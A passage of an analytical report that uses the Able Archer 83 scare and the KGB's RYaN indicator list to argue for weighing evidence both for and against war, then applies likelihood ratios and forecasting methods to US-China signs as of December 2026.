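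Miles thinks the near-war is a myth. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the scenario turned to nuclear weapons, which would have been odd if Soviet commanders had feared a real attack. The Politburo discussed domestic business when it met on 15 November. Yesin, whose memory of a combat alert supports the view that war was close, also said that Soviet commanders knew NATO was only exercising.

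One objection to Miles is that Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and made important decisions from his hospital bed, so Politburo minutes might not record them. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits, and that the Politburo had met promptly after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner in September. Still, former officials may prefer not to remember being frightened, and the KGB's central archives have never been generally open to scholars. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) also reports that the State Department removed several American records from its official history of the period.

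The two sides disagree less than the titles of their publications suggest. The National Security Archive concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch, and Miles accepts that relations were very tense and that Soviet leaders worried about war by accident. Miles has the better evidence on the exercise itself, because he draws on Warsaw Pact records from the time, while the claim of a near-launch depends heavily on one man's memory. *A Cold War Conundrum*, Fischer's study for the CIA, describes a major war scare in the Soviet Union that year. But according to Miles, Fischer also pointed out that senior Soviet officials said they had not known about Able Archer.

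They also disagree about how much RYaN mattered. Miles calls it a research project that was not yet guiding decisions, and says that professionals such as Markus Wolf, the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought it a waste of time. The National Security Archive sees it as a source of danger. If Miles is right, the list did little harm because the people who understood it ignored it, which is not a point in its favor.

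### A list with no room for good news

The published instructions told agents what might point to an attack but little about what would count against one. They also warned that an attack would probably be disguised as manoeuvres or training. An exercise was therefore a reason for alarm, and evidence that it was only an exercise could look like part of the disguise.

A list like that can only confirm existing fears. It also breaks a rule of probability. If seeing a sign would raise an estimate, not seeing it must lower the estimate, and the two possible results, weighted by their likelihood, must average to the starting figure. The common indicator from the earlier example appears about 61 percent of the time and raises a 5 percent estimate to about 7 percent. When it is absent, the estimate falls to about 1.3 percent. An observer who records only the appearances will keep raising the estimate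 even if nothing has changed.

In 1983 the Warsaw Pact had several pieces of evidence that each deserved more weight than a month of blood-bank reports, and each could have pointed toward war or away from it. According to a Soviet general quoted by Miles, the military listened every hour to the test signal on NATO's system for releasing nuclear weapons and believed it would recognise a real order. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff stayed out of the exercise, partly to show Moscow that it was a rehearsal.

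By August 1984 some of the people running RYaN had seen the problem. Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf that the indicators needed revision and spoke of "the problem of not getting deceived" by them. Wolf wanted constant checks on whether particular developments amounted to a crisis. But that summer the KGB had also set up a 50-officer division to coordinate the programme, and Unredacted puts the total of new RYaN posts at 300.

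After reading about a "rather stunning array of indicators" concerning the Soviet Union, Reagan wondered whether its leaders were frightened of the United States and said he would like to discuss it with them face to face, according to the National Security Archive (2013). Military preparations can be a sign of fear as well as a plan to attack. Anyone keeping a list of signs for the United States and China should therefore note beside each one what evidence would count against the alarming explanation and when to look for it.

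### Forecasts, news counts and scorecards

Researchers have developed several ways to combine evidence without simply counting warnings, but nobody has tested whether any of them can predict war between nuclear powers.

One approach is to replace a large question with several smaller ones. *Future Indices* (2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a method in which experts choose measurable trends that bear on a possible future, such as trade or research funding. A crowd of forecasters predicts those trends, and researchers combine the forecasts to judge whether the world is moving toward that future. Researchers can soon check each forecast against events, but this doesn't test whether the experts chose the right trends. The paper demonstrated the method without establishing a track record on the larger questions. If two trends share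 a cause, the combined result can also count its effect twice unless researchers correct for the overlap.

Conditional trees deal with that problem more directly. An expert names an event that would change their estimate of some distant outcome, then says what they would look for next if it happened and if it did not. Each new forecast is conditional on the earlier answers, so a sign that was already predictable adds little. For the United States and China, the first branch might be whether the trade truce survives January. If it lapses, the next might be whether the military talks continue.

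The Forecasting Research Institute tested the method in *Conditional Trees* (2024). It interviewed 21 AI experts and three skilled generalist forecasters, who produced 75 questions about the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Eight highly accurate forecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their minds. On average, the questions from the interviews that would be settled by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

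That result is encouraging, but "informative" here means that eight people expected to change their minds, not that they would have been right to do so.

Measuring how much information an indicator provides is still useful. If an observer sees a 20 percent chance that the truce will lapse in January, and a lapse would raise their estimate of a slide toward war from 5 to 12 percent, then a renewal should lower it to about 3.3 percent. The average change is 2.8 percentage points. A public Chinese demand that an American company stop training a model might raise the same 5 percent estimate to 40 percent, but if the observer gives that demand a 1 percent chance, the average change is only about 0.7 points. These figures are invented, but they show why a question about a routine deadline can be more useful than one about a dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen.

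Other researchers, such as the US Federal Reserve economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello, track risk through news coverage. Their monthly geopolitical risk index measures the share of newspaper articles that discuss wars, terrorism, military build-ups and similar dangers, with separate series for threats and acts. In *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (2022), they compared the automated count with human readers' judgments of a sample of articles, and checked that the index rose during known wars and crises. They also found that higher readings tend to come before lower investment and employment.

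These checks support the index as a measure of how much newspapers report on danger, and of its economic effects. They are much weaker evidence that it can predict a particular war. A jump in the index could reflect fighting that involves neither China nor the United States, and reports of the same crisis in ten newspapers are not independent warnings.

Tsinghua University has a more direct measure. Its researchers score events between China and other major powers, using Chinese official and press reports, and convert the scores into a monthly rating from −9 (confrontation) to 9 (friendship). The series goes back to 1950, so it can help check whether relations recover after shocks. Outsiders can compare the ratings with well-known crises, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether they predict wars. The method also gives a bad event less weight when relations are already poor.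 That may describe ordinary diplomacy well, but it makes the rating less sensitive when a warning of war is most needed.

The scorecard closest to the subject of AI is JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), which assesses the two countries in seven areas: policy, hardware, models, finance, energy, society, and military affairs. For most of these, it lists a few developments to watch, including whether Washington tightens its chip controls and whether the dangers of models such as Anthropic's Mythos push the two governments to cooperate. *Beyond the Benchmarks* openly describes its ratings as qualitative judgments and does not test them against past outcomes.

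The scorecard measures who is ahead in AI and which way the lead is moving. In its downside scenario, governments put security before economics, with slower AI progress and less investment. None of its scenarios is a war. A change in the lead could raise the risk of war if one side began to fear permanent defeat, but the scorecard does not measure that fear. The bank warns that the scorecard's seven areas "do not operate independently", since energy limits computing power and export controls determine which chips a country can use. The indicators in this report are not independent either.

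### The reading for early December 2026

The table gives the position at the start of December. The directions are judgments, and several of them could reasonably differ.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Direction | Main alternative explanation | Next dated event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summits and the trade truce | Trump and Xi met for the third time this year on 19 November; the truce still holds | Toward managed rivalry, weakly | Both leaders want calm for now and may be postponing disputes | G20 summit, 14–15 December; truce expires 10 January |
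| Export controls | Washington restricted overseas chip use; Beijing extended its minerals suspension but added robot licences | Slightly toward a slide | The Nvidia scandal and rivalry between American departments | Minerals suspension ends 27 January; data-centre grace period ends 17 February |
| AI talks | The leaders discussed AI; nobody has confirmed a separate November session | Neutral | Ordinary diplomatic delay | G20 summit; no date for a formal session |
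| Military talks | Officers met in Shanghai on 18–20 November | Toward managed rivalry, weakly | Beijing did not want to spoil its own summit | Working group in 2027; no day announced |
| Activity around Taiwan | More than 100 ships in early November, about 70 by mid-month; far fewer aircraft than in 2025 | Slightly toward a slide | Separate autumn operations that overlapped | None announced |
| Espionage cases | Washington blacklisted Megaspeed; China still holds two American researchers | Neutral | Policing, publicity and bargaining | G20 summit, a possible occasion for releases |
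| Official language | Xi spoke of peaceful unification; China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures | Neutral | Each speaker was addressing a different audience | The new US Congress meets in January |
| AI-specific signs | No public demand that the other side halt an AI project | Toward managed rivalry, very weakly | A government might make the demand in private or prefer surprise | None announced |

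Eight rows do not mean eight independent pieces of evidence. For a combined estimate, it is better to sort the readings by probable cause and give each group one likelihood ratio. These ranges are guesses informed by the earlier cases:

- The effort to protect the presidents' relationship, from 0.5 to 0.8. It probably explains the summit, the surviving truce, the Shanghai talks and some of the mild language. Such signs should be less common in a slide, but Japan's talks in 1941 are a reason not to go lower.
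- The dispute over chips and Nvidia, from 1 to 1.8. It covers the new rule, the blacklisting and the threat of countermeasures, and perhaps the robot controls.
- The ships, from 1 to 1.5. China had sent a similar number to sea the previous December without a war, and the fall in flights is a reason for caution about the upper figure.
- The absence of a demand over AI, from 0.9 to 1. Its absence is slightly reassuring, but a government could easily hide such a demand.

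Multiplying the lowest figures gives about 0.45, and multiplying the highest gives about 2.2. An observer who started at 5 percent would therefore finish between about 2 and 10 percent, and using the middle of each range would leave the estimate almost unchanged. The starting figure is invented, so the main result is that the public evidence from the autumn changes the odds of a slide by at most roughly a factor of two in either direction.

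Counting alarming events would have given a much higher estimate. An analyst who picked the five most alarming items from November (the chip rule, the Megaspeed blacklisting, the threat of countermeasures, the robot controls and the naval deployment) and gave each a likelihood ratio of 1.8 would have raised the estimate from 5 percent to 50 percent. But at least three of those items belong to one dispute, and the analyst would have left out every reassuring sign.

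### Why summits, controls and warships appeared together

November's signs look contradictory if each government is assumed to have a single attitude toward the other. Xi met Trump at the airport, breaking almost five decades of precedent, and praised his work on US-China relations. The Straits Times also reported that the first accounts of the meeting gave no starting date for the promised tariff cuts, and that American lawmakers were close to a deal to ban Chinese cars. On 20 November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as tests of a fragile détente.

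Different people were responsible for these events and worked to different timetables. The presidents controlled the tone of the summit, Treasury and White House officials drafted the chip rule, and naval staffs plan long voyages well ahead. Each event could have happened in much the same way even if neither government had decided to move closer to war.

Mutual dependence explains part of the restraint. JPMorganChase observes that Washington has been reluctant to retaliate while it needs Chinese minerals, and China still needs foreign chips. Each government has a reason to stay friendly while trying to need the other less. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the summit would not change America's basic choice to compete with China, and Beijing has made a similar choice.

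This is what a managed rivalry should look like, but it may not last. If both countries manage to replace the supplies they get from each other, each will have less to lose from a break. A friendly summit would then be weaker evidence of restraint than it is now.

The more alarming explanation is that the warmth is a cover and the ships show China's real intentions. Egypt staged signs of calm before attacking Israel in 1973, so this is possible. But there has been no public sign of the costly preparations that a large invasion of Taiwan would require. That is fairly strong evidence against an invasion in the next few months, though much weaker evidence against a blockade.

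Several trade arrangements reach deadlines in January. If a quarrel over trade ended them all, and the AI talks with them, an observer should record one serious break in relations rather than several. If Beijing also cancelled naval talks without naming a grievance, or its coastguard began inspecting freighters bound for Taiwan, a trade quarrel would no longer be enough to explain the pattern, and the observer should give those signs separate weight.
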